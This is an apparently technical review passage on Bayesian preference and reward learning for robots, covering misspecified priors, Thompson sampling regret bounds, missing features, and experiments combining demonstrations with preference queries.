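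With the original prior, which includes only θ = 0 and θ = 0.5, the robot may never ask about the choice it faces every day. The user would mostly pick the fast route under either value, so asking would gain only 0.01 bits. Suppose the robot can also show a detour with 20 more units of distance and 5 fewer units of speed. The detour is worse by 5 if θ = 0 and better by 5 if θ = 0.5, so asking about it gains 0.94 bits. The detour is actually better by 35 for the real user, who chooses it. This answer makes the robot 99.3% sure that θ = 0.5. No further question can gain more than 0.06 bits, so the robot stops asking if there is even a modest penalty per question. The answer is also what the robot would expect if θ = 0.5, so it doesn't warn the robot that its prior is wrong.

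*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) describes the underlying problem. An active learner uses its model both to choose data and to interpret them, so a wrong model harms both steps. The paper also bounds the resulting squared prediction error. Part of the bound shrinks as data accumulate, but a term C·B² remains. B is the largest error of the best available candidate, and C is the largest ratio between how often a situation arises in use and how often the learner samples it. If a situation makes up 10% of a robot's work but only 0.1% of its questions, C is at least 100. A further term can raise or lower the bound, depending on whether errors from fitting the data add to the model's own bias or offset it. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

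Simulations by Sloman and colleagues suggest that choosing questions for information gain can harm preference learning when the learner's model is wrong. Their simulated people chose between accepting a gamble and getting nothing, with 200 gambles in the pool. The learner assumed expected utility theory, in which people weight each outcome by its probability. When the simulated people followed that theory, questions chosen for information gain led to good predictions sooner than random questions did. In other simulations, people followed cumulative prospect theory, in which they distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. Over 1,000 of these simulated experiments, each with 100 questions, the informative questions led to systematically worse predictions across the pool than random ones. The gap tended to be larger when the learner's model was further from the truth.

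Economists have studied a similar loop between beliefs and data. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines a state in which an agent's strategy is optimal given its beliefs, and its beliefs are the best fit, in KL divergence, to the data that the strategy generates. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) states that in many learning problems with a short-sighted agent, the agent's action can converge only to such an equilibrium. These results do not carry over directly to a robot that asks questions to gain information, because its aim is different. But the robot can get stuck in a similar way if its beliefs lead it to ask questions whose answers leave those beliefs unchanged.

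### Missing features

When the robot lacks a feature, it can attribute that feature's effect to a correlated one, in answers as well as in demonstrations. Suppose again that the robot has no feature for noise, and that the user would give up 1.5 units of speed to reduce noise by one unit. In every pair of routes the robot shows, the route with an extra unit of distance is also one unit quieter. The user then answers exactly as someone would who had θ = 3.5 and didn't care about noise. If θ = 3.5 is in the support, the robot settles on it and predicts the answers perfectly.

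The error appears when distance and quiet don't vary together. A route with one more unit of distance, three units less speed and the same noise is worse by 1 for the user, but the robot scores it as better by 0.5 and takes it. If distance and quiet are only loosely correlated in the questions, the weight on distance captures part of the user's preference for quiet, and the rest appears as unpredictability in the user's answers.

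*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports this with neural networks and a simulated robot that spoon-feeds a patient. A robot trained on the reward model's output succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model could observe the food, but only 4% of the time when it could not. The reward model that could not observe the food put weight on a joint angle and on parts of the robot's movement that have no bearing on the true reward, and too much weight on one component of the distance between spoon and mouth. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the task did not require that information.

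The missing variable can also be a fact about the person. Suppose a user is in a hurry on 60% of days, when the fast route is better by 1, and relaxed on the other 40%, when the careful route is better by 5. On average, the careful route is better by 1.4. But if the user always picks the better route for the day, they pick the fast route 60% of the time, and a robot that doesn't record whether they are in a hurry learns that the fast route is better.

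*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general version of this result. If the learner learns from comparisons of random pairs and can express any reward function, it ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer an option to each alternative. The strength of people's preferences affects the ranking only through these probabilities.

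### Good predictions and bad behaviour

A low D(w) means the robot predicts answers well on average over its questions. But when the robot plans, it searches for the behaviour with the highest learned reward, which may be unlike anything it asked about. Suppose a learned reward function is correct for 999 trajectories in every 1,000 and far too high for the last one. About 99.8% of random comparisons don't involve the bad trajectory, so the reward function predicts answers almost perfectly, but a planner that maximises it will choose the bad trajectory every time.

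Tien and colleagues found failures of this kind in three simulated tasks. They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons, labelled according to the true reward, and gave the model all the information it needed. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
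| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the first task, the robot arm folded up and spun at high speed, because speed and reward were slightly correlated in the training data. In the second, most training examples approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed distance instead of a smaller absolute distance, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The learned rewards scored these behaviours above those of the robots trained on the true reward, so the policy search was not at fault. These experiments did not exclude the true reward in advance, and a prior that excludes it adds an error that more answers to the same questions cannot remove.

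Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much a highly capable agent would need to know about the true reward to be safe. In their model, the reward function must contain at least this many bits of information about the true one:

(1 / attainability) × KL(safe level ‖ level from optimising an arbitrary reward)

Both levels are average true rewards, with negative rewards counted as zero in the second. Attainability is the highest chance that a capable agent can bring about any particular outcome it aims for. With a safe level of 0.5, an arbitrary level of 0.01 and an attainability of 0.001, the bound is about 2,300 bits. Each preference answer supplies at most one bit, so a designer using only such answers would need at least that many. But the theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent,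 so learning about one gives no information about the others. A reward function built from a few features is far easier to learn, if the features are the right ones.

### When the pseudo-true reward is good enough

For some purposes, the closest wrong model is enough. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that in linear regression with a fixed noise level, the candidate closest in KL divergence also has the smallest squared prediction error. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, notes that statisticians usually assume that the best-fitting parameter is the one of interest, though the two can differ. They can differ in preference learning because a robot needs the right ranking, and the closest reward function may rank the options wrongly, as the split between θ = 0.5 and θ = 4 shows.

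The KL formula gives a guarantee for a single choice. Suppose the user picks the better option with probability p > ½. Any candidate that ranks the worse option at least as high must predict that choice with probability q ≤ ½, so its divergence on this question is at least KL(p‖½). For the fast and careful routes, p is 0.73 and this lower bound is 0.111 nats, so any candidate with a smaller divergence must favour the careful route. If the support contains such a candidate and the robot keeps asking this question, the pseudo-true reward fits at least as well and therefore also favours the careful route.

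For the delivery robot, the candidates below the threshold are the values of θ between 1 and about 3.2. If its prior included θ = 1.5, which has a divergence of 0.026, the robot would learn to take the careful route without considering θ = 2. θ = 4 also favours the careful route, but its divergence of 0.273 is too large for it to beat θ = 0.5. When the user's preference is weak, the threshold is close to zero and the guarantee seldom applies, but picking the wrong option then loses little reward (only 0.08 units at p = 0.52).

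The guarantee covers only the choice the robot asks about. If the robot asks a mixture of questions, the candidate with the lowest average divergence can still be wrong about one important choice. The pseudo-true reward is therefore safest when the questions resemble the decisions the robot will have to make and the prior's support contains a good approximation for each decision.

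## How much feedback is needed when the true reward has a little probability?

Feedback can raise a prior probability only if it is above zero. Suppose the demonstrations give θ = 2 a probability of 1% and split the rest evenly between θ = 0 and θ = 0.5. Enough honest answers will then correct the delivery robot. The number needed depends on how small the probability is, but who chooses the evidence can matter far more.

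### When the questions are fixed

Suppose the robot keeps asking whether the user prefers the fast or the careful route, whatever it currently believes. Write ε for the prior probability of θ = 2. After n answers, the log-odds of θ = 2 against θ = 0.5 are on average

ln[2ε / (1 − ε)] + n·D

where D is 0.257 nats, the KL divergence between the user's real answers and the predictions of θ = 0.5. The first term is negative and fixed, and the second grows steadily. They cancel at

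n = ln[(1 − ε) / (2ε)] / D

so the number of answers grows with the logarithm of 1/ε.

| Prior probability of θ = 2 | Answers until it draws level with θ = 0.5 | Answers until the robot takes the careful route | Answers until it is 95% sure of θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 5 | 17 |
| 1% | 15 | 13 | 27 |
| 0.1% | 24 | 22 | 36 |
| One in a million | 51 | 48 | 62 |

If the prior probability of the true reward is ten times smaller, the robot needs about nine more answers. It switches to the careful route slightly before the two values of θ become equally probable, because it maximises expected reward, and the careful route has the higher expected reward once θ = 2 has a probability of about a third.

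These figures assume the user's answers come in their average proportions, but real answers vary a good deal. When θ = 2 starts with a probability of 1%, in about one run in six it is still less probable than θ = 0.5 after 30 answers.

The logarithm also limits the harm from repeated demonstrations. Each time the distracted user demonstrates the fast route, the log-odds move 0.84 nats towards θ = 0.5, and each answer moves them back by 0.257 nats on average. Undoing one demonstration therefore takes a little over three answers, and undoing ten takes about 33.

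A poor choice of question can increase the number of answers needed more than a small prior does. If the robot asks only about the detour with 20 more units of distance and 5 fewer units of speed, a user with θ = 0.5 would take it 99.3% of the time, and the real user always does. D is then only 0.0067 nats, so starting from a prior of 1%, the robot needs about 580 answers instead of 15.

When the weights are continuous, the relevant probability is that of a small neighbourhood around the true reward, which is small even under a uniform prior. Li, Zhao and Gu (2026) show in *High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling* that, under a uniform prior over the unit ball in d dimensions, the weights within a distance h of the true ones have a probability of at least (h/2)^d. For four features and h = 0.1, this bound is one in 160,000, or 12 nats. A low prior probability near the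 true reward is therefore normal, and fixed questions that separate the candidates can overcome it.

### When the robot learns only from what it does

Now suppose the robot asks no questions. It makes a delivery, the user presses thumbs up or thumbs down, and the robot picks the next route. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. Each action earns a reward and provides evidence about that action only.

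Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, is a popular way to choose actions in such problems. At each step, it samples a model from the posterior and takes the action that is best under that model. It therefore takes each action with the posterior probability that the action is best.

Suppose the robot considers only θ = 0 and θ = 2, and its prior gives θ = 2 a probability of 1%. The fast route has no extra distance from people, so its reward does not depend on θ. Suppose it gets a thumbs up half the time. The careful route gets one 73% of the time if θ = 2 and 27% of the time if θ = 0. If someone made the robot take the careful route on every delivery, θ = 2 would become as probable as θ = 0 after about 10 deliveries, or about 30 if its prior probability were one in a million. But a robot that uses Thompson sampling takes the careful route only when it draws θ = 2. On average,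 that first happens on the hundredth delivery with the 1% prior, and on the millionth with the one-in-a-million prior. Until then the robot learns nothing about θ, because the fast route gets the same ratings under both hypotheses.

This is the hard case that Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, use to measure how much a poor prior can cost. The only informative action is the one that the prior disfavours. In general form, the careful route succeeds with probability ½ + Δ under the true model and ½ − Δ under its rival, and the fast route succeeds half the time under both. With p for the true model's prior probability and T for the number of actions, a rough calculation gives the size of the loss:

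- Each careful delivery provides about 8Δ² nats of evidence when Δ is small, so the robot needs on the order of 1/Δ² of them to raise p by a fixed factor.
- Careful deliveries come once in 1/p deliveries, so this takes on the order of 1/(pΔ²) deliveries.
- Each fast delivery loses Δ, so the total loss is on the order of 1/(pΔ), but it can never exceed ΔT.

A large Δ limits the loss because the mistake is easy to discover, and a small Δ limits it because each mistake loses little reward. The loss is greatest when these two limits are equal, at Δ ≈ 1/√(pT), where it is on the order of √(T/p). Liu and Li prove a lower bound of this order. They also prove a matching upper bound for problems with two actions and two models, provided no single outcome can change the odds between the models by more than a fixed factor.

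They also analyze the case where p is close to 1. Thompson sampling then still tries the worse action a fraction 1 − p of the time, and in the hard instance it gets evidence only from these attempts. The loss is of order √((1 − p)T), and the upper and lower bounds again match. Ignoring constants, a robot that starts with 1% probability on the true reward can lose a hundred times as much as one that starts with 99%.

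The constants are too loose to predict an actual loss. The lower bound is about √(T/p)/238, and the upper bound is more than 1,490√(T/p). With p = 1% and rewards between 0 and 1, the upper bound stays above the largest possible loss for more than 200 million actions. The theorems are useful for showing how the loss scales and what makes a problem hard.

### The inverse posterior

The proofs rest on a curious fact about the inverse of the true model's posterior probability. Call this probability pₜ before delivery t. By Bayes' rule, after a rating x,

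1/pₜ₊₁ = Σₘ P(m)·P(x | m) / [pₜ·P(x | true model)]

where the sum runs over all the models m, with their current probabilities P(m). To find the average of the right-hand side, multiply it by the real chance of each rating, which is P(x | true model), and add up the results. That factor cancels, each model's chances over all ratings sum to one, and so do the models' probabilities. What remains is 1/pₜ. The average of the inverse therefore never changes, a property that makes it a martingale.

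For the delivery robot, 1/pₜ is also the average wait for the next careful delivery, which starts at 100 deliveries. A thumbs up on the careful route raises the probability of θ = 2 to 2.7% and cuts the wait to 37, while a thumbs down lowers the probability to 0.37% and extends the wait to 270. Since a thumbs up comes 73% of the time, the average wait after this first try is still 100. Most runs recover, and their waits shrink towards one. But a shrinking share of runs, where the early ratings were bad by chance, have increasingly long waits, which keep the average at 100.

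The same property means that in at least 90% of runs, the true model's probability never falls to a tenth of its starting value, so bad luck seldom makes a poor prior much worse.

### Who bears the loss

Averages over the prior can hide this problem. *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Bubeck and Liu, 2013) proves that with K actions and n rounds, the average loss of Thompson sampling is at most 14√(nK) for any prior. But this average weights each problem by its prior probability, so a user whose true reward has a prior probability of 1% could lose up to a hundred times the average without violating the bound.

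Liu and Li's lower bounds assume nothing about how the models relate to each other, but most practical problems have some structure. For example, if the fast route also passed people at some distance, its ratings would depend on θ, and the robot would learn about θ on every delivery. The experiments in *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) change the shape of the prior, which is a milder error than making the truth improbable and the favourite action uninformative. Regret always grew more slowly than time with Gaussian, t-distributed, exponential and beta priors, though it varied more at first under some of them.

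Changing the algorithm can also help. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2021) starts from an even simpler trap, with N equally likely models. The first action pays 0.5 under all of them, and the second pays 1 under the true model and at most 0.4 under the others. Until the algorithm draws the true model, it takes the first action and its posterior does not change. After N rounds, the algorithm has never tried the second action in about 37% of runs.

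Zhang's remedy favors optimistic models by multiplying each model's weight after every round by exp(λ × the best reward available under that model). The best reward is 1 under the true model and 0.5 under the others, so the true model's weight grows by λ/2 nats per round relative to each of theirs, even without evidence. With λ = 1/√T, its weight matches the others' combined weight after at most about 2√T·ln N rounds. For N = 1,000,000 and T = 10,000, that is about 2,800 rounds, whereas ordinary Thompson sampling has a 1% chance of trying the better action in all 10,000 rounds combined.

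Li and colleagues prove that regret under such a bonus again depends on the logarithm of the inverse prior probability near the truth, and that this holds with high probability, not just on average. Their theorem requires the true reward function to be among those considered. Another drawback is that the bonus leads the robot to test false models that predict high rewards.

### Why a grain of truth guarantees little over short horizons

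Researchers call a small but positive probability on the truth a "grain of truth". A grain of truth is enough if the robot keeps learning for long enough. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* that many systems do not have that long. A news site, for instance, may get only a few chances to recommend an article before a new reader leaves. If the delivery robot gives θ = 2 a probability of 1% and learns by Thompson sampling, a user who orders 20 deliveries has an 82% chance of never seeing the careful route.

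Simchowitz and colleagues therefore ask a different question. Suppose that a robot serves many users, whose true reward functions follow a distribution P, but its prior is P′. How much more would it have earned with P as its prior? Their answer for Thompson sampling over H rounds is

expected reward lost ≤ 2H²·B·TV(P, P′)

Here B is the largest possible difference in mean reward between the best and worst actions. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two priors' probabilities for any one event. If one user in a thousand has θ = 2 and the robot's prior puts that share at θ = 0.5 instead, TV is 0.001.

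The proof compares two robots, one with each prior. At any step, the chance that they act differently is at most the distance between their posteriors. That distance, averaged over possible histories, is at most twice the distance TV between the priors. Over H steps, the chance that the robots' histories differ is therefore at most 2H·TV. If they differ, the loss is at most B in each of the H steps, which gives the second factor of H.

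With H = 20, B = 1 and TV = 0.001, the bound is 0.8 units out of a possible 20. With TV = 0.025 it reaches 20, so it no longer rules anything out. The bound also gives no useful guarantee for a particular user. If P contains only the user with θ = 2 and P′ gives that value 1%, the distance is 0.99, far above 0.025. The bound is reassuring only when the prior is nearly right about the whole population, and then it stays small even if the prior completely excludes a few users.

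The loss can grow with the square of the horizon, as the upper bound allows. For problems with many more actions than rounds, Simchowitz and colleagues construct priors for which the loss is close to ½H²·TV, within a factor of four of the upper bound when B = 1. They also show that a similar guarantee cannot hold for every Bayesian method. A tiny change in the prior can completely change the behaviour of an algorithm that always takes one particular action if its prior gives any probability to that action being best.

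### Losses that never fade

The short-horizon bound leaves open what happens later on. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, study systems that obtain their prior knowledge from a trained predictive model, such as one that guesses from a headline how many readers will click on an article. When the model amounts to a Bayesian prior that is wrong, and the K actions are independent of each other, their bound for rewards between 0 and 1 is

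average regret per round ≤ √(K·ln K / (2T)) + √(K·KL(true prior ‖ robot's prior) / 2)

The first term is the loss normally incurred while learning, and it shrinks as T grows. The second term contains the KL divergence between the priors for a single action and does not shrink. It becomes infinite if the robot's prior excludes something that occurs.

Cai and colleagues give an example in which the loss stays constant, which a constant upper bound alone doesn't prove. They explain it by what they call screening. Under Thompson sampling with a correct prior, an action whose probability of being best is below 1/T is tried less than once on average. Screening is a large part of an informative prior's value, because the system avoids spending time on options that are unlikely to be best. But if the prior is wrong, the rejected action produces no data that could correct it. *Contextual Thompson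 Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to problems where the situation changes from one decision to the next.

This seems to contradict older theorems, which show that Thompson sampling's regret per round vanishes under any fixed prior that rules nothing out. Cai and colleagues reconcile the two by noting that the older theorems fix the problem and let T grow, while the worst-case results allow a harder problem for each T, with less probability on the truth as T grows. In Liu and Li's lower bound, for example, √(T/p) equals T when p = 1/T, so the regret per round stays constant however large T is. A robot that gives the true reward a prior probability of 0.1% can thus perform badly over 1,000 deliveries, though it would recover over many millions.

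If none of the candidates is correct, even an unlimited number of actions may not help. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, classify what Thompson sampling does with two actions and two wrong models that disagree about which action is better. Their classification depends on which model fits the results of each action better, in KL divergence:

| Results of the two actions | Long-run beliefs | Long-run regret |
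|---|---|---|
| Each model fits better when the robot follows its advice (self-confirming) | Settle on one model, partly by chance | None, or the full gap between the actions on every round |
| One model fits better for both actions (uniform dominance) | Settle on that model | None if its advice is right |
| Each model fits worse when the robot follows its advice (self-defeating) | Fluctuate forever | The gap between the actions, times the share of rounds spent on the worse one |

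Their example of the last case is a firm that underestimates how strongly customers react to prices, and is unsure whether demand is high or low. When it charges the high price, it sells less than either model predicts, which favours the low-demand model and its low price. When it charges the low price, it sells more than either model predicts, which favours the high-demand model again. If the firm instead overestimates the reaction, it settles permanently on one price, which may be the wrong one.

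In the self-confirming case, the starting probabilities affect which model wins, and later data do not remove this effect. Giving the true model a little prior probability prevents both this and the self-defeating case, because on average no rival fits the data better than the true model, whatever the robot does. In Liu and Li's hard instance, the results of the favourite action fit both models equally well, which is the worst that can happen when the prior includes the true model.

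Errors can persist without adding much regret. Dai (2025), an earlier paper also called *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, simulated Thompson sampling with a quadratic model of rewards that were not quadratic. The estimates settled on different values in different runs, but average regret was fairly close to that of a correct model.

### From deliveries to questions

Most of this theory concerns systems that learn from the rewards of their own actions. With preference queries, the robot can ask about the careful route without taking it. A query also compares the robot's favourite with an alternative, so the answer can be informative even if the robot is sure which one it would choose. In the robot's version of Liu and Li's hard instance, asking the user to compare the two routes would make θ = 2 as probable as its rival after about ten answers, and the robot would be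 95% sure of it after about 16. Under Thompson sampling, the first piece of evidence takes a hundred deliveries on average to arrive. The factor of 1/p comes from the rule for choosing actions, and a fixed list of questions avoids it.

The martingale property does carry over, because it follows from Bayes' rule and holds however the robot picks its questions. If the user answers as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, there is at most a 10% chance that the answers will ever reduce the true reward's probability to a tenth of its prior value.

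A robot that chooses its questions by information gain falls somewhere in between. The most it can gain from finding out whether θ = 2 is true equals its uncertainty about that, which is 0.08 bits at a probability of 1% and 0.00002 bits at one in a million. If each question carries a penalty, the smaller gain is effectively zero.

In the detour example, the robot that excluded θ = 2 stopped after asking about the detour, because no further question could gain it much. If it gives θ = 2 a probability of 1% instead, it starts in the same way, and the user's answer raises that probability to 2%. If the robot can also offer a long way round, with 10 more units of distance and 10 fewer units of speed, asking about it gains 0.12 bits, because a user with θ = 0.5 would almost never choose it and one with θ = 2 almost always would. If the penalty is lower than that, the robot asks, the user chooses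 the long way round, and the probability of θ = 2 jumps to 75%. A second such answer raises it to 99.8%, so three answers are enough, compared with 27 or more when the robot could offer only the fast and careful routes. But if θ = 2 starts at one in a million, asking about the long way round gains only about 0.00008 bits, and the robot stops as if it had excluded θ = 2.

A robot that uses sampling to choose a question can also miss the true reward. If a hypothesis has a probability of 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 independent samples will not include it. Simchowitz and colleagues extend their bound to algorithms that base each choice on n posterior samples, and to more general decision problems that could include asking questions. But the bound becomes n times larger. With 100 samples and 20 rounds, it is uninformative unless the total variation distance is below 0.00025.

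Data that the robot did not choose itself can supply the missing evidence. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) simulates pairs of Thompson samplers with different priors and suggests that shared data may help the one with the worse prior correct it sooner, though it does not test this explanation separately. For the delivery robot, the equivalent would be comparisons chosen by a person or another robot.

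The bandit results apply again when the options in a comparison are real deliveries. For example, the user might get one route in the morning and another in the afternoon, then say which was better. Researchers call this a dueling bandit, and every poor option the robot tries adds to its regret. According to Li and colleagues, a 2024 version of the optimism bonus achieves nearly the best possible expected regret from such pairwise feedback when rewards are linear in the features. Without a bonus like this, a robot that picks both routes by Thompson sampling will mostly compare the fast route with itself and learn nothing from the answer.

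## What have experiments with demonstrations followed by preferences found?

In most experiments, a robot that has seen demonstrations needs fewer preference queries than one that starts with a uniform prior. Poor demonstrations shrink this advantage, and a few experiments have found them harmful. In all the robot experiments, the prior may give too little probability to the region around the true weights, but it never excludes them, because the researchers choose true weights that the robot can represent and the prior gives every neighbourhood of weights some probability.

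### One demonstration or three

Palan and colleagues tested DemPref on three simulated tasks: driving on a highway, Lunar Lander, and Fetch Reach, in which a robot arm must reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a box. Each task has three or four features. The researchers picked a true weight vector, generated demonstrations by optimising it, and had a simulated person answer 25 queries. They compared zero, one and three demonstrations, running each condition eight times. They measured accuracy by the average cosine of the angle between the true weights and the weights in the robot's distribution. The cosine is 1 when the directions match.

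With one demonstration and ten queries, the robot was as accurate as it was with preferences alone after 30 queries in the driving task, 35 in Lunar Lander and 20 in Fetch Reach. Two of these figures exceed the 25 queries that the paper describes, so they come from either longer runs or extrapolation. The simulated person answered according to the same Bradley–Terry model that the robot assumes, so the savings in queries could be smaller with real people.

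Three demonstrations worked better than one in Lunar Lander and, for the first ten queries, in the driving task. In Fetch Reach, three did worse than one but better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the demonstrations, because the arm is harder to control. But the demonstrations came from an optimiser that knew the true weights, not from a person controlling the arm. DemPref's shortened update, which omits the Boltzmann denominator, may also contribute, because it can favour the wrong weights even when the demonstrations are perfect. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

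Palan and colleagues also varied the quality of the demonstrations directly. For the driving task and Lunar Lander, they generated 100 demonstrations and kept the best and the worst. They then compared ordinary DemPref with Iterated Correction, the variant in which the demonstration stays on the screen until the person ranks something else above it. After the worst demonstration, DemPref needed about 20 queries in Lunar Lander, and far more than 25 in the driving task, to match Iterated Correction with ten queries. After the best demonstration, it needed about 15 in Lunar Lander and about 20 in the driving task.

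Iterated Correction therefore helps most when the demonstration is bad, perhaps because the robot can easily find something better to show. Part of its advantage may come from more informative answers, since people rank three trajectories instead of picking one of two. In a separate test, the robot learned as much from a ranking of three options as from a choice of the best of five. The comparison also didn't include a robot that had no demonstration, so it doesn't show whether the worst demonstration was worse than none.

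A larger test by Bıyık and colleagues used 100 random reward functions in each of four tasks. A robot given one demonstration was clearly more accurate than one given none, especially during the first few of 15 queries. Each demonstration was the best available trajectory for the simulated user, so the test shows how much demonstrations help in the best case. Bıyık and colleagues warn that too many imprecise demonstrations might harm DemPref, and they leave open how many to use.

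In Palan and colleagues' user study, 15 people trained a real Fetch arm using both IRL with five demonstrations and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 queries. The researchers chose these numbers so that both methods would be about equally accurate for a simulated user. Participants still judged that the DemPref robot did the task better, and they preferred to train with DemPref (p = 0.02 for both). They did not find DemPref easier to use, and several complained that each query took 45 seconds to generate.

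The robots trained by IRL often didn't try to reach the goal. In several cases, IRL had put too much weight on avoiding the box, and in one of the test layouts the box was closer to the robot than in training. Robots trained with a single demonstration followed by queries had much less of this problem. The study did not test learning from preferences alone, so it supports adding queries to demonstrations but provides no evidence that people benefit from starting with a demonstration.

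### When the demonstrator plays badly

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested demonstrations followed by preferences on nine video games, with a neural network that learned the reward from screen images. The agent first imitated an expert's games. It then practised with a reward model trained on up to 6,800 comparisons between clips lasting less than two seconds. In most runs, a program with access to the game's score made the comparisons.

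Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress from preferences alone, because it never produced behaviour worth comparing. A fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single game, was enough to improve play significantly.

The exception was Enduro, a racing game in which demonstrations made the agent worse. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to the expert's poor play, since the trained agents outperformed the expert in every condition. The training method may have prolonged the damage, because it keeps the demonstrations in the agent's memory permanently and keeps training the agent to value the expert's actions above the alternatives. Unlike the influence of a Bayesian prior, which weakens as answers accumulate, this training pressure does not fade by itself.

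Preference feedback doesn't always correct what an agent learned from demonstrations, and can sometimes undo it. In Private Eye, an agent that only imitated the expert played well, and adding preference feedback made its play much worse. The harm disappeared when the system also automatically generated comparisons that always ranked the expert's clips above clips of the agent's early behaviour.

### Modelling the demonstrator's competence

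A poor demonstrator may choose carelessly or have the wrong idea of what is good. In *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning*, Hao, Jain and colleagues (2023) model these faults separately for a system that starts with demonstrations and then learns from rewards by Thompson sampling. The demonstrator acts on weights drawn from a Gaussian around the true ones, with standard deviation 1/λ, where λ is the demonstrator's "knowledgeability". The usual Boltzmann parameter β, which they call "deliberateness", sets how consistently the demonstrator acts on those weights.

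Suppose the delivery robot allows for a user who acts on a mistaken value of θ, where the error has a standard deviation of 1. The same error affects every demonstration, so ten repetitions of one mistake no longer count as ten independent pieces of evidence. After ten demonstrations of the fast route, the probability of θ = 2 falls from a third to about 2%, instead of 0.004%. The robot then needs about 11 answers, instead of 33, to make θ = 2 as probable as θ = 0.5.

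Hao and colleagues also derive a bound on regret that depends on which actions the demonstrator took. Let m be the average number of different actions in the demonstrations, ε the chance that the best action is not among them, K the number of available actions, and C the expected gap in reward between the best and worst ones. Over T rounds,

average regret ≤ √(T·m·(ln m + ε·ln(K/ε))) + C·T·ε

With 100 actions, 10,000 rounds and no demonstrations, the corresponding bound is about 2,100. If the demonstrations narrow the choice to five actions and miss the best one 0.1% of the time, the bound falls to about 350 (with C = 6, roughly the value for the Gaussian rewards in the paper). But if they miss it 5% of the time, the last term alone is about 3,000, and the demonstrations no longer improve the bound. The bound averages over problems drawn from the prior and assumes that demonstrators behave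 as modeled, so it does not apply to a user who makes mistakes the model leaves out.

In Hao and colleagues' simulations, a system that knew the demonstrator's competence had much lower regret, while one that used the same data but assumed the demonstrator had acted at random improved only marginally. *Informed Posterior Sampling* (2023) extends the comparison to tasks with many steps. In RiverSwim-25, where an agent must swim against a current to reach a large reward, regret was 33,500 when the learner treated the demonstrations as ordinary experience and 108 when it modelled the expert's competence. The expert's behaviour had the form that the learner assumed, so the gain may not be as large with human demonstrators.

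### Finding the neglected features

People are often careful about some features and careless about others. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, therefore give each feature its own reliability βᵢ:

P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(β₁w₁Φ₁(ξ) + β₂w₂Φ₂(ξ) + …)

Only the product βᵢwᵢ affects the demonstrations, so somebody who cares about a feature but forgets it while demonstrating looks exactly like somebody who doesn't care. If the delivery robot's user has θ = 2 but gives distance an eighth of the attention that speed gets, the demonstrations will look like those of an attentive user with θ = 0.25, and no number of similar demonstrations can distinguish the two users.

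The robot can still work out which features to ask about. A person who attends to the height of a cup will keep it at a similar height each time, while features the person ignores tend to vary more. Merker and colleagues measure the variance of each feature across the demonstrations and compare it with that of simulated demonstrators who either attend to the feature or ignore it. The robot then considers every possible set of neglected features and uses Bayes' rule to pick the most probable one. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, from 16 for four features to 256 for eight, so a language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task.

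In this version, the robot names the neglected feature and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. It then treats those demonstrations as highly reliable for that feature and less reliable for the others. In simulations with a robot arm carrying coffee, this usually recovered the true reward faster than asking about randomly chosen features. The result was less clear for height above the table, because demonstrators who ignored it happened to do well on it anyway.

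Twelve people then taught a real robot arm. The researchers told all of them the four objectives and compared three ways of asking for demonstrations. The robot either gave no guidance, first showed how it would do the task, or named the feature that the earlier, simulated demonstrations had neglected. On a scale where 1 is the full range of true reward, the extra demonstrations improved the result by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. They made it worse by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after the robot's own attempt.

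Most of the improvement came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations, not from the demonstrations themselves. When Merker and colleagues analysed the same data without separate reliabilities, the gain of 0.021 became a loss of 0.017. When they used the correct reliabilities for all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The request was also ambiguous. In response to "distance to the laptop", some people stayed as far away as possible, while others showed how close was acceptable.

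### Rebuilding the prior feature by feature

In a follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues replaced the extra demonstrations with preference queries. Their robot uses the same diagnosis to sort features into well taught, underspecified (relevant but neglected) and irrelevant. It approximates the prior learned from demonstrations with a Gaussian, which it edits separately for each group.

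| Feature | Centre of the new prior | Precision (one over the variance) |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Underspecified | Zero | Zero, so the prior is flat |
| Irrelevant | Zero | Up to that of a typical well-taught feature |

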